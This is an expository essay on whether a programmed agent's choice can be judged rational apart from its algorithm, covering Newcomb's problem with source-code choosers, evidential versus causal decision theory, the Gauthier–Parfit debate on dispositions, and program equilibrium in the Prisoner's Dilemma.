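# Whether a programmed agent's choice can be judged rational apart from the algorithm that produces it

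## Newcomb's problem when the chooser is a program

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. A predictor forecasts whether someone will take one box or two, and uses the forecast to decide whether to fill one of the boxes or leave it empty. Two respectable principles of choice give opposite answers about how many boxes to take. Nozick remarked that almost everyone found the right answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it was. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, in which 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one, according to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

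Newcomb's problem is more realistic when the chooser is a computer program, because the predictor only has to read the source code or run a copy of it. Predicting a person's choice would take near-miraculous insight into their brain or character. The program's code determines which boxes it takes and, through the prediction, what is already in them. One-boxers and two-boxers would both rather own a program that takes one box, but they disagree about whether this makes taking one box rational.

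### The boxes and the source code

Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The Predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in box B if and only if the forecast was one-boxing. The Predictor is seldom wrong and has now left, and the agent knows all of this. That leaves four possible payoffs:

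| | Forecast: one-boxing (B is full) | Forecast: two-boxing (B is empty) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the source-code version, a programmer submits a program that can output only ONE or BOTH. The Predictor reads the program, predicts its output, and fills box B or leaves it empty by the same rule as before. A machine then runs the program, and the programmer collects the contents of whichever boxes the output names. The Predictor can forecast the output perfectly by running a copy of the program beforehand if the program always halts, uses no random numbers, and gets the same inputs in both runs.

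Making the chooser a program weakens an old objection to Newcomb's problem, that its conditions are impossible. After Martin Gardner described the problem in *Scientific American* in 1973, hundreds of readers wrote in, and Nozick went through the letters for Gardner's follow-up column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and five proposed some form of cheating. The remaining 17 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, or held that no such predictor could exist. Those 17 had a case when the chooser was a human being with free will and a brain that nobody could scan, but their case is much weaker when the chooser is forty lines of code.

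The website Constructor Theory describes a version in physical terms, in which the chooser is a deterministic automaton and the predictor knows both its initial state and the laws that govern it. The prize is puppies instead of money. Under these rules, the only possible courses of events are that the automaton opens one box after a forecast of one, or opens both after a forecast of both. In the money version, the $1,001,000 and $0 outcomes in the table would therefore never occur.

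### Two arguments

The case for two-boxing is a dominance argument. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, states the principle that if you prefer one option to another whether or not X is true, and your choice cannot causally affect X, then you should prefer that option. Let X be "box B is full". If it is full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 against $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 against nothing. Either way the second box adds $1,000, and nothing the agent does now can change what the Predictor did earlier. Yudkowsky illustrates this by giving box B no back, so that a friend standing behind it can see whether the million is there. Whatever the friend saw, if they cared only about the agent's bank balance, they would hope the agent took both boxes.

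The case for one-boxing is that it has the higher expected payoff. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) calculates that if the Predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

One obvious way to break the tie is to restrict dominance to cases where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, as many of the letter writers proposed. A full box is much more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing, so dominance would not apply. Nozick had considered this restriction in his original paper and rejected it, and Gardner's column repeats the example that changed his mind. A man knows that either S or T is his father. S died young of a painful inherited disease, and any child of S will die of it too. The gene that causes the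 disease also inclines people towards scholarship. The man slightly prefers an academic career to professional baseball, but he might reason that he should choose baseball because an academic choice would be evidence that S is his father. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice changes how probable it is, for him and for us, that S is his father, but it doesn't affect who his father is.

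I take the example to show that a correlation between act and state is not enough by itself to set dominance aside. It doesn't show that Newcomb's problem is the same kind of case. Nozick was careful to note that whatever makes one case clear and the other unclear might also be a reason to decide them differently. One possible difference in the source-code version is that the Predictor has just worked through the agent's program, whereas a gene contains no model of the man's deliberation.

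The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls it an oversimplification to argue that, with a perfect Predictor, the agent should take one box because the only possible payoffs are $1,000,000 and $1,000. The one-boxer certainly gets the million, but would still have done better by taking both boxes, because the million was already there. Perfect prediction means that two of the table's four outcomes will not occur, but they still matter to the two-boxer's claim, which is about what would have happened. This is at least easy to picture when the chooser is a person, but it is harder to say what "would have done better" describes for a deterministic program that outputs ONE every time it receives this input.

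### The two formulas

Each argument belongs to a general theory of choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the outcomes are that the act, taken as evidence, makes probable. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the value of what they would bring about. Write u(a, s) for the payoff of act a in state s. Then:

EDT: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(a > s) × u(a, s)

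Both sums run over the possible states, here "B is full" and "B is empty". P(s | a) is the conditional probability of the state given the act. The expression a > s means "if the agent were to do a, then s would hold", and P(a > s) is the probability that this is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker suggested the second sum in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. They called the first sum "value", meaning how welcome the news of the act would be, and the second "utility". Other versions of CDT build the causal facts into the states and give the same answer in Newcomb's problem.

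For EDT, let p be the Predictor's accuracy, the same for both choices. Then:

V(one-box) = p × 1,000,000

V(two-box) = (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

One-boxing comes out ahead when (2p − 1) × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000, that is, when p is greater than 0.5005. So the Predictor need not be anything special. A forecaster who beats a coin by a tenth of a percentage point is good enough. (The exact threshold assumes that the agent values money linearly, as Nozick pointed out about the readers who had calculated it.)

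For CDT, let q be the agent's credence that box B is full. The choice has no causal influence on the box, so the probability that the box would be full if the agent took one box is just q, and so is the probability that it would be full if the agent took both:

U(one-box) = q × 1,000,000

U(two-box) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The difference is $1,000 whatever the Predictor's record, because the record enters the calculation only through q, and q cancels.

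An agent who knows that she follows CDT expects the Predictor to have foreseen this, so with a 99% accurate Predictor her q is 0.01. For her, CDT values two-boxing at $11,000 and one-boxing at $10,000. EDT also values two-boxing at $11,000, but it values one-boxing at $990,000. The theories therefore disagree only about how much she would have had if she had taken one box instead. William Bamberger, an economist among Gardner's correspondents, stated the causal side's objection that the one-boxer has compared the average takings of people who one-box with those of people who two-box, and that neither average measures what a given individual's own alternatives are worth.

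Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write both theories in a form closer to code:

EDT(P, x) = the act a that maximizes E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximizes E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

Here V stands for the payoff and E for its expectation. P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what she has observed, and G is a graph of what causes what. The operator *do*, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets the act to a given value and recalculates only the variables causally downstream of it. The contents of box B are not downstream, so they do not change. Yudkowsky and Soares note that formulas like these can be read as procedures that someone could program into a machine, so in the source-code version someone could submit either one. The Predictor would leave box B empty after reading the CDT program, which outputs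 BOTH, and would fill it after reading the EDT program.

In the second case, EDT has to condition on each act, which is impossible for an act with probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent who is certain from the start that she will two-box has no defined value for one-boxing, so she two-boxes, and her certainty turns out to be correct. This is a curiosity for human choosers but a practical worry for a deterministic program with access to its own source code, since the program might prove what it will output before it finishes comparing the options.

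### Act, policy, decision function, program

"The program's choice" can mean at least four things, and a verdict on one need not apply to the others. An *act* is what the agent does on one occasion, such as taking only box B. A *policy* assigns an act, or a probability for each act, to every observation the agent might make. A *decision function* is the mapping from inputs to outputs that a program computes, where the inputs can include the agent's goals and beliefs as well as its observations. A *program*, or algorithm, is the step-by-step procedure that computes this mapping.

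Here are four programs for a chooser who observes the Predictor's accuracy p and also takes the two prizes as inputs:

```
always_one(p, small, large):
    return ONE

fixed_cutoff(p, small, large):
    if p > 0.5005: return ONE
    else: return BOTH

compare_values(p, small, large):
    value_one  = p * large
    value_both = (1 - p) * large + small
    if value_one > value_both: return ONE
    else: return BOTH

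one_test(p, small, large):
    if (2 * p - 1) * large > small: return ONE
    else: return BOTH
```

With an accuracy of 0.99 and the usual prizes, all four programs produce the same act. If the observed accuracy drops to 0.5, however, `always_one` still returns ONE while the other three return BOTH, so `always_one` carries out a different policy. The other three share a policy for the usual prizes, but `fixed_cutoff` ignores the prizes and so computes a different decision function from `compare_values` and `one_test`. For example, if the small prize is raised to $900,000 and p is 0.9, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $1,000,000, so `compare_values` and `one_test` return BOTH while `fixed_cutoff` returns ONE.

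Assuming exact arithmetic, the last two programs return the same output for every possible input, because the test in `one_test` is the comparison in `compare_values` with the terms rearranged. They are still different programs, since `compare_values` calculates and stores two expected values and `one_test` calculates neither. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with two pocket calculators of different design, which will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 if both work.

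Two copies of one program share a decision function. Agents that share a decision function also share a policy if their goals and beliefs match, and agents that share a policy act alike on the same observation. None of these implications holds in reverse, so an observer who sees a machine take one box learns very little about what kind of chooser it is.

In the standard problem, the Predictor uses the source code only to find out what the program will output. It would therefore treat `compare_values` and `one_test` alike, and it would make no distinction between a program that works through the whole CDT sum and a one-line program that prints BOTH. A problem is *decision-determined* when its payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, and not on how the agent arrives at it.

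In Newcomb's own version, the box stayed empty if the Predictor foresaw that the agent would base the choice on a random event. The online article *Newcomb's Problem* points out that this rule violates "algorithm-independence", and suggests supposing that the Predictor can foresee coin flips too. Neither stipulation is needed if the Predictor runs a copy of the program, with independent random draws, and fills the box when the copy outputs ONE. If the program outputs ONE with probability r, the box is full with probability r and the agent takes the extra thousand with probability 1 − r, for an expected total of r × 1,000,000 + (1 − r) × 1,000. An even coin yields $500,500. The total is highest at r = 1, so randomizing gains nothing even without a special penalty.

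### What both sides accept

The programmer's decision is uncontroversial. Submitting a program happens before the forecast and helps cause it, so even CDT must count its effect on box B. If the Predictor misreads some programs and is right with probability p, a program that outputs ONE is worth p × 1,000,000 to the programmer, and a program that outputs BOTH is worth (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000. EDT gave the same two values for the acts. CDT gives them here because the correlation between program and forecast is causal at this stage.

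Yudkowsky makes the same observation about people. According to every decision theory, an agent who could irrevocably resolve to take one box before the Predictor examines her should do so. He uses this to distinguish Newcomb's problem from cases like the disease-gene one, where a causal reasoner has no motive to commit in advance. A boy's vow at the age of ten to play baseball doesn't change who his father is, but a programmer who submits `always_one` has very probably caused the Predictor to put a million dollars in the box. This is decent evidence that the two kinds of case differ in structure, but it concerns commitments made before the prediction, and a two-boxer can accept all of it.

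When the program runs, Box B is already full or empty, and CDT's formula applied to the output itself favors BOTH by $1,000. This is not inconsistent, because the formula has compared different options at different times. Causal theorists can therefore hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts their position, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing is irrational. Robert Heppe, one of Gardner's letter writers, thought the situation equivalent to one in which the human moves first and in the open. The programmer literally does so, but it is disputed whether anything similar is true of the program while it runs.

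Two claims need to be kept apart:

1. Of the programs that one could submit, a program that outputs ONE has the highest expected payoff.
2. When that program runs, outputting ONE is the rational act.

Everyone accepts the first claim, but they disagree about whether it establishes the second. Causal decision theorists reject the second claim. Defenders of EDT accept it without relying on the first, since their formula directly favours one-boxing. Others argue that the first claim implies the second. Some of them hold, as functional decision theory (FDT) does, that an agent ought to choose the output of her decision function rather than a single physical act. Others reason that an agent can't have the predictor read one program and then run a different one.

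## A disposition worth having and an act worth doing, 1969 to 2001

One-boxers usually end up much richer than two-boxers, and they like to ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis answered for the two-boxers that they aren't rich because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Their box was already empty when they chose, so they could decide only whether to take the thousand, not whether to have a million.

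Lewis took the general moral from Gibbard and Harper, who wrote in 1978 that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrationality will be richly rewarded. Lewis preferred "pre-rewarded", because the irrational act doesn't cause the reward. On this view, a person benefits from being disposed to one-box, even though one-boxing is a mistake.

### Can a predictor reward irrationality?

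This reply assumes that one-boxing is irrational. The Predictor fills box B for anyone who seems likely to take only that box, whether or not they are rational. Lewis therefore asked whether one-boxers should at least accept that, whatever rationality turns out to be, a good enough predictor could enrich irrational people. He tried to build a case that would convince a defender of evidential decision theory, but couldn't.

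Suppose the Predictor now leaves the million only for people who are about to make a choice that is irrational under EDT. Let m₁ be the agent's credence that the million is there if she takes one box, and m₂ her credence that it is there if she takes both. One-boxing is irrational under EDT when m₁ is less than m₂ + 0.001 (the 0.001 is the thousand as a fraction of the million). But then the Predictor pays one-boxers, so m₁ is close to 1 and m₂ is close to 0, which makes one-boxing rational. If two-boxing is irrational instead, m₁ is close to 0 and m₂ is close to 1, so two-boxing is the better choice. If the options tie, the Predictor pays nobody, both credences are close to 0, and the extra thousand breaks the tie. The story contradicts itself in every case, because a credible promise to reward an act is evidence that the act pays, which makes it rational under EDT.

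A one-boxer can consistently deny that anyone foreseeably gets rich by choosing irrationally, and Lewis conceded that the dispute was a standoff. *Richness and rationality*, a later paper on the same argument, agrees that the one-boxers' riches do not settle whether causal decision theory is adequate.

### Gauthier's principle

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that two-boxers were wrong to judge the disposition and the act separately. His main examples were about agreements. On the received view, as MacIntosh (2013) describes it, an action is rational if and only if it maximizes the agent's expected utility, and an intention is rational if and only if it is an intention to do such an action. Someone who reasons this way is called a *straightforward maximizer*.

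Gauthier applied the test to dispositions instead. His book *Morals by Agreement* (1986), as quoted in Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), defines a disposition to choose as rational exactly when no other disposition would lead its owner to choices with higher expected utility. Gauthier added that if a fully rational agent's dispositions to choose are rational, then her choices are rational too. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, named this the Inheritance Principle. Together, these claims imply that an act can be rational even though another available act would have higher expected utility, if it expresses the best disposition to have.

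The disposition Gauthier had in mind was *constrained maximization*. A constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements even when breaking them would pay, and otherwise maximizes like anyone else. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, she does this only with people who are similarly disposed.

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) illustrates the problem with a story adapted from Hume. My crops ripen next week and yours a week later. We would both do better by harvesting together than alone, but once you have helped me, helping you would take work and gain me nothing. I am about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, so I have no reputation to protect, and I have no particular feelings about you. If I decide by looking only at the consequences of each act, I won't help you. You know this, so you don't help me, and we both harvest alone.

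Some illustrative numbers show how much depends on what the neighbour can see. Say that a harvest is worth 10 to a farmer who works alone, that receiving help adds 5, and that giving it costs 3. Two farmers who help each other get 12 each, and one who takes help without returning it gets 15. Let t be the probability that the neighbour correctly reads whether I will return the help, and suppose that he helps only if he thinks I will. Then:

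Constrained maximizer: t × 12 + (1 − t) × 10 = 10 + 2t

Straightforward maximizer: t × 10 + (1 − t) × 15 = 15 − 5t

The constrained maximizer does better when t is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. The neighbour plays the Predictor's role in Newcomb's problem, but has to be much more accurate than the 50.05% that was enough there. Gauthier called people "translucent" if others can partly see their dispositions, and his argument needs people to be fairly translucent. An obvious objection is that it would be better still to seem trustworthy and cheat when nobody is looking. Gauthier eventually gave up the claim that people can't deceive each other, and suggested that being able to promise sincerely is worth more than successful cheating. This objection matters less for programs, since a program can't hide a different disposition from a party that reads its source code.

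The 1994 paper also argues for the principle from what a sincere assurance requires. To assure you sincerely that I will return your help, I must intend to return it and believe that I will. I can't believe this if I know that I will have sufficient reason not to return it and that I act on my reasons. So unless I can make myself irrational later, I can give the assurance only if I think that returning your help is what I will have most reason to do.

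Gauthier considers an objector who says that harvesting alone is the best a rational person in this position can do, much as Lewis said that two-boxers never had a million to choose. He replies that rationality doesn't limit what someone can do in the way that strength or skill does. A rational person chooses among her possible acts, and it would be surprising if choosing well made her life go worse by her own standards. The objector then allows that her assurance gives her some reason to help, but says that this reason will weigh less when the time comes. Gauthier answers that if she can foresee this, she can't give the assurance now. She might well give a sincere assurance and later break it, but she can't choose that whole course in advance.

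### Rational irrationality

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, replied that acquiring a disposition and acting on it are different things to do, and that one can be rational while the other is not. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. An act is rational if, of the acts open to the agent, it is the one with the best expected results for her.
2. Causing oneself to have a disposition is an act, so the same test applies to it.
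3. Other people respond to dispositions that they can see, so a disposition can bring benefits that do not come from the acts it produces.
4. These benefits can outweigh the harm that those acts do.
5. So it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational, later on, to act on it.

Gauthier rejects the first premise for acts that express a disposition. Parfit therefore needed examples where almost anyone would find the later act irrational, and he took one from Thomas Schelling, who had written about threats and bargaining. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe, and will probably kill the whole family if he does open it. The man takes a drug that makes him crazy for a short time, and begs the robber to go ahead. The robber can't coerce him now, so his best move is to flee. Parfit called this *rational irrationality*, because taking the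 drug was rational on any plausible theory but what the man does under its influence is not.

Darwall thought that Gauthier could agree with Parfit about this case, because the Inheritance Principle covers dispositions to choose by some principle of conduct, and a drugged man's flailing follows no principle. But in *Reading Parfit* (1997), Gauthier accepted that the crazy acts were rational, arguing that they were what convinced the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, finished in 1994 and published in 2001, Parfit changed the story to remove this defence. The robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the acts have no good effects. The man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's view still implies that the man acts rationally, as long as the harm his acts do is smaller than the benefit of being in that state.

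Parfit also gives the example of Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. The desire makes her life go better overall, but it also drives her to work until she is exhausted and depressed, which she believes is bad for her. She could stop only if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her. Parfit has her conclude that her acts are irrational but that she is not. The example is weaker against Gauthier than it first appears, because he measured utility by preferences and not by how well someone's life goes. If Kate prefers better books to rest, her overwork may simply maximize her utility. Darwall raises a related difficulty for Gauthier. A farmer who comes to prefer keeping agreements will keep them as a straightforward maximizer, so it isn't clear why the harvest case calls for a new theory of rationality.

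### The accidental threat

Parfit's best-known case is about threats. He defines a threat as a declaration that one will do X unless the other person does Y, where doing X would be worse for both. A *threat-fulfiller* always carries out threats and a *threat-ignorer* always ignores them, whatever the consequences.

Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One of them becomes a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he enslaves the other by regularly threatening to set it off. Killing him would not help her, since the bomb explodes unless he keeps dialling a secret number. But she can free herself by becoming a threat-ignorer. He can see that she has changed and knows that if he threatened her again he would end up blowing himself up, so he stops making threats.

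Then they both have bad luck. The bomber forgets for a moment that she has changed, and threatens to blow them both to pieces unless she gives him a coconut. She knows he will do it, but she ignores the threat, as she is now disposed to do, and they both die.

Suppose a free life is worth 100 to the captive, slavery 10 and death 0, and the chance of such a lapse is 1%. Becoming a threat-ignorer is then worth 0.99 × 100 = 99, against 10 for remaining a slave. It would still be worth doing if the chance of a lapse were 80%. Once the lapse has happened, refusing is worth 0 and handing over the coconut is worth at least 10. Parfit concludes that the captive was right to change herself and is not an irrational person, but that refusing the coconut is irrational.

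### Gauthier's revisions

Gauthier at first accepted that refusing was rational, and wrote of Parfit's objection, "We are unmoved". He later changed his mind about this case, and *Bombs and Coconuts* tests three versions of his principle. The table lists each version on the left and gives what it implies for three cases, assuming that being trustworthy has made the agent's life as a whole go better.

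| It is rational to act on a disposition if one... | The accidental threat | The same threat, if the disposition once saved the captive's life | A promise that one could safely break in secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (A) acquired it in the reasonable belief that this would make one's life go better | Refuse | Refuse | Keep it |
| (B) still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better | Need not refuse | Refuse | Keep it |
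| (C) has reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better now | Need not refuse | Need not refuse | Break it |

Version (A) was Gauthier's original view, and he moved to (B) in response to the coconut case. When the bomber makes his fatal threat, the captive learns that becoming a threat-ignorer was a disaster, so (B) no longer supports acting on the disposition. Parfit then supposes that the captive would have died earlier if she hadn't become a threat-ignorer, perhaps by obeying a fatal order. Acquiring the disposition did make her life go better, so (B) again implies that she should let herself be blown up. He adds that a rescue party has just landed, so she would soon be free if she handed over the coconut. It is hard to see why a past benefit should count in favour of dying now.

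Version (C) gives the intuitive answer in all the coconut cases, but it abandons what Gauthier wanted to defend. Trustworthiness benefits people while they are negotiating agreements. When they have to keep one and are not negotiating another, it is often only a disadvantage. The farmer leaving for Florida would do better to lose the disposition once his own crops are in, so (C) implies that he should not return the help.

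Parfit also considers the reply that if the captive's disposition is so strong that she cannot hand over the coconut, it may make no sense to say that she ought to. He answers that, in the sense of "can" relevant to "ought implies can", someone could have acted otherwise if nothing but her desires and dispositions stopped her. If determinism is true and we required more than this, no act would ever be irrational. A deterministic program's output could not have been different without different code or inputs, but if Parfit is right, this does not by itself put the output beyond criticism.

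### Does rationality pass from a disposition to its acts?

Gauthier's earliest argument for the inheritance of rationality began from the standard theory. He argued that we should start by maximizing with our acts, notice that a different conception of rationality would serve us better, and adopt that one. Shelly Kagan suggested to Parfit an objection to this argument. If the standard theory is true, the new conception is false, because the two are incompatible. If the standard theory is false, its support gives us no reason to accept the new conception.

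Darwall finds a better argument in *Morals by Agreement*, on which the rationality of persons comes first and the rationality of acts derives from it. Choosing a disposition is then only a way to find out what an ideally rational person would be like. This avoids Kagan's dilemma, but Darwall sees a tension. Gauthier counts a disposition as rational because it serves an end, the agent's utility, which raises the question of why serving that end doesn't make an act rational too. Consequentialists in ethics have long used a single end to judge motives and acts separately, and they accept that a good person may sometimes do the wrong thing. The Inheritance Principle therefore needs support that doesn't reduce to the benefits of having the disposition.

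The argument from sincere assurance is the best candidate. Parfit replies that it shows at most that it would be useful to believe that keeping the agreement is rational. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require being called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but still false. Parfit's example seems decisive against any inference from a belief's usefulness to its truth, and Gauthier had already accepted the general point using his own demon example. Gauthier can still say that clear-sighted straightforward maximizers will miss out on some agreements, but this disadvantage doesn't show that they reason badly.

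Gauthier's exchange with Lewis over nuclear deterrence raised the further question of whether the acts are part of what makes the policy good. Lewis held that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do so. Gauthier answered that anyone who accepts a policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit denies that the policy requires them. In his view, the intention or disposition deters an attacker or persuades a neighbour to help, and the acts that follow are unwelcome side effects. We can want a situation in which these acts will happen and still think them irrational.

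This is convincing when an agent can have the disposition and not act on it, as people can. It is less clear when the other party, in knowing the agent's disposition, knows what the agent will do. The farmer's neighbour would not help if he could see that the farmer would not return the help. Returning the help doesn't cause the neighbour to give it, so Parfit can still call it a side effect, but if the neighbour is a perfect judge of character, the farmer never gets help without returning it.

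To show that even on Gauthier's view the captive should drop her disposition when the bomber makes his threat, Parfit suggests that it would be in her interests to have a further disposition to lose any disposition that becomes disastrous. This argument has trouble because the bomber can see her dispositions. If she is disposed to stop ignoring threats as soon as ignoring them becomes disastrous, she will give in to every credible threat, the bomber will know this, and she will be his slave again. The further disposition would help her only if it were hidden from him or confined to cases like a lapse of memory.

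### Does the case depend on someone's mistake?

The accidental threat does need a mistake. A bomber who never forgets will never threaten a transparent threat-ignorer, so the threat-ignorer will never have to choose between a coconut and her life. Her disposition then only benefits her and never leads her to act irrationally, so the question of whether a rational disposition makes such an act rational does not arise.

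The case also needs her disposition to be rather crude. A captive who ignored every threat except those made by honest mistake would keep her freedom and survive the bomber's lapse. Since the islanders can't deceive each other, the bomber couldn't get the coconut by pretending to forget. He would have to make himself forgetful, and that possibility might be a reason for her not to allow the exception. Parfit quotes Gauthier's remark that any qualification might reasonably have seemed likely, in advance, to make the disposition less valuable, and he stipulates that only the unqualified disposition would have been as good for her. He also warns Gauthier that if this disposition can have exceptions, so can trustworthiness, starting with promises that one could safely break in secret.

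Parfit's general thesis doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake. The constrained farmer loses 3 by returning his neighbour's help and gets nothing further for it, although each has read the other correctly. In the robbery, too, everyone understands the situation. But both cases are limited as objections to Gauthier. Returning a neighbour's help does not look irrational to most people, so the harvest is hardly a counterexample, and the drugged man isn't choosing by any principle. The accidental threat is the one case where someone acts on a principle with obviously terrible results, and it happens only because the bomber forgot.

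The philosopher Richard Chappell later used the threat-ignorer against Yudkowsky's defence of one-boxing. Newcomb's problem is closer to the harvest in that, even when the Predictor makes no errors, the one-boxer gives up $1,000, just as the farmer gives up a day to work in his neighbour's field. The main difference is that the farmer knows he has already received his neighbour's help, while the one-boxer cannot see into box B.

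## Games in which players submit programs that read each other

Gauthier's farmers help each other only if they can read each other's character, so critics could ask how well people do this and which characters a person can adopt. In the 1980s, game theorists found a setting where these questions have exact answers. Each player submits a computer program, and each program reads the other before moving. A player's disposition is then the text of her program, and she can adopt any disposition she can write as code.

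The economist Ken Binmore suggested games of this kind in his two-part paper *Modeling Rational Players*. In the first part (1987), he complained that game theory had at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium for games in which moves convey information, each with a serious claim to be the right one. In the second (1988), he modeled the players as Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer). Before play, they exchange their Gödel numbers, which are whole numbers that encode each machine's full instructions. If each machine tries to work out the other's move by simulating its reasoning, neither ever finishes. Binmore took this regress to show that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal.

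If players could submit any rule for responding to each other's rules, no collection of rules could contain every possible response to its own members. With k possible rules and two moves, there are 2^k ways to assign a move to each rule the opponent might have, and 2^k is always greater than k. Programs avoid this problem because only some of these responses are computable, and each program is a finite text that another program can take as input.

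### A program that recognises itself

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, applied Binmore's idea to the best-known game in the field. Two players each choose, once and without communicating, to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Row's payoff comes first:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row gets one point more by defecting, whatever Column does. This is the same dominance argument as the one for taking the second box. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player would gain by changing her own choice alone. But Anatol Rapoport argued in 1966 that two fully rational players who know each other to be rational will reach the same answer, like two good students doing the same sum. He concluded that they should cooperate, since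 they will either both get 2 or both get 1. Howard found this argument strange, and he wanted to avoid what he called the murky waters of free will and backwards causation. He therefore replaced the players with programs and did not assume that they were rational.

In the new game, each player submits a program that takes the text of the other player's program as input and must output C or D. The two outputs are the moves, and the players receive the payoffs in the table.

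An obvious program to submit is one that runs the opponent's program to see what it will do and then picks the best response. Howard pointed out that two such programs would simulate each other forever. On second thoughts the simulation also seems unnecessary, since D is the best response to either move, so why not submit a program that always outputs D? Howard's answer was a program that he called MIRROR and later authors call CliqueBot:

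```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent has the same text as CliqueBot: return C
    else: return D
```

This program seems to need a complete copy of its own text inside itself, plus the instructions for comparing, so it isn't obvious that anyone can write it. Howard solves this by writing the instructions once, and then again in quotation marks. The program checks that the first part of the opponent's text matches the quotation, and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. He did this in 37 lines of BASIC, and learned just before publication that R. P. McAfee had found the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper.

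The next table gives the payoff to a player who submits the program on the left against each of three opponents. CooperateBot always outputs C and DefectBot always outputs D.

| Program submitted | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against CliqueBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A player who faces CliqueBot gets 2 by submitting an exact copy. Any other text makes CliqueBot defect, so the player gets 1 if their program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so two CliqueBots form an equilibrium in which both cooperate. Howard also imagined a tournament in which five copies of CliqueBot and five of DefectBot all play each other once. Each DefectBot scores 9 in total. Each CliqueBot scores 13, with 2 from each of the other four CliqueBots and 1 from each of the five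 DefectBots.

### Program equilibrium

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea and gave it its general form in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the moves are programs. It consists of one program for each player, chosen so that no player could get a higher expected payoff by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. In Tennenholtz's paper, programs contain no loops, so they always halt, and a player who submits invalid code receives a very low payoff. A program may output a probability for each move instead of a single move.

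Tennenholtz's main result is that a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by randomizing their moves independently and each player gets at least her *threat point*. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff that the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above it is 1, because her best response to an opponent who always defects is to defect too. The proof generalizes CliqueBot. All the players submit the same text, which assigns each of them a part to play, and if one player submits something else, the others' programs hold her to her threat point.

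The theorem's equilibria include mutual cooperation, but also many other outcomes. Suppose both players submit the same program, which has Row always cooperate and Column cooperate with probability 0.6. Row expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and Column expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. This is a bad deal for Row, but she would get at most 1 by submitting another program, so it is an equilibrium. Two DefectBots are also an equilibrium. The theorem therefore shows that players who choose their programs rationally can cooperate, but it does not imply that they will.

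### Why exact matching is fragile

CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own. Howard noted that someone could add a few spaces to a line of his BASIC program, adjust the matching line of data, and get a program that recognises itself just as well. The two versions would then defect against each other, and both owners would get 1 instead of 2. Players would need to agree on the exact text beforehand, which is hard for people who have no other way to make an agreement.

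Matching also makes a player's payoff depend on how her program is written, which arguably should not matter. Two programs can compute the same decision function in different ways, as `compare_values` and `one_test` did in Newcomb's problem. The Predictor treated those two alike, but CliqueBot would cooperate with at most one of them. A player who faces CliqueBot is therefore not in a decision-determined problem.

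Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma. This was partly an answer to the objection that two players with identical programs are one individual, so that no proper game takes place. Programs that share a subroutine can differ in everything else, so they can still be separate individuals. Cooperation remains fragile, however, because two programmers could write the subroutine differently. A list of approved opponents has a similar weakness, because someone has to anticipate every program that deserves to be on it.

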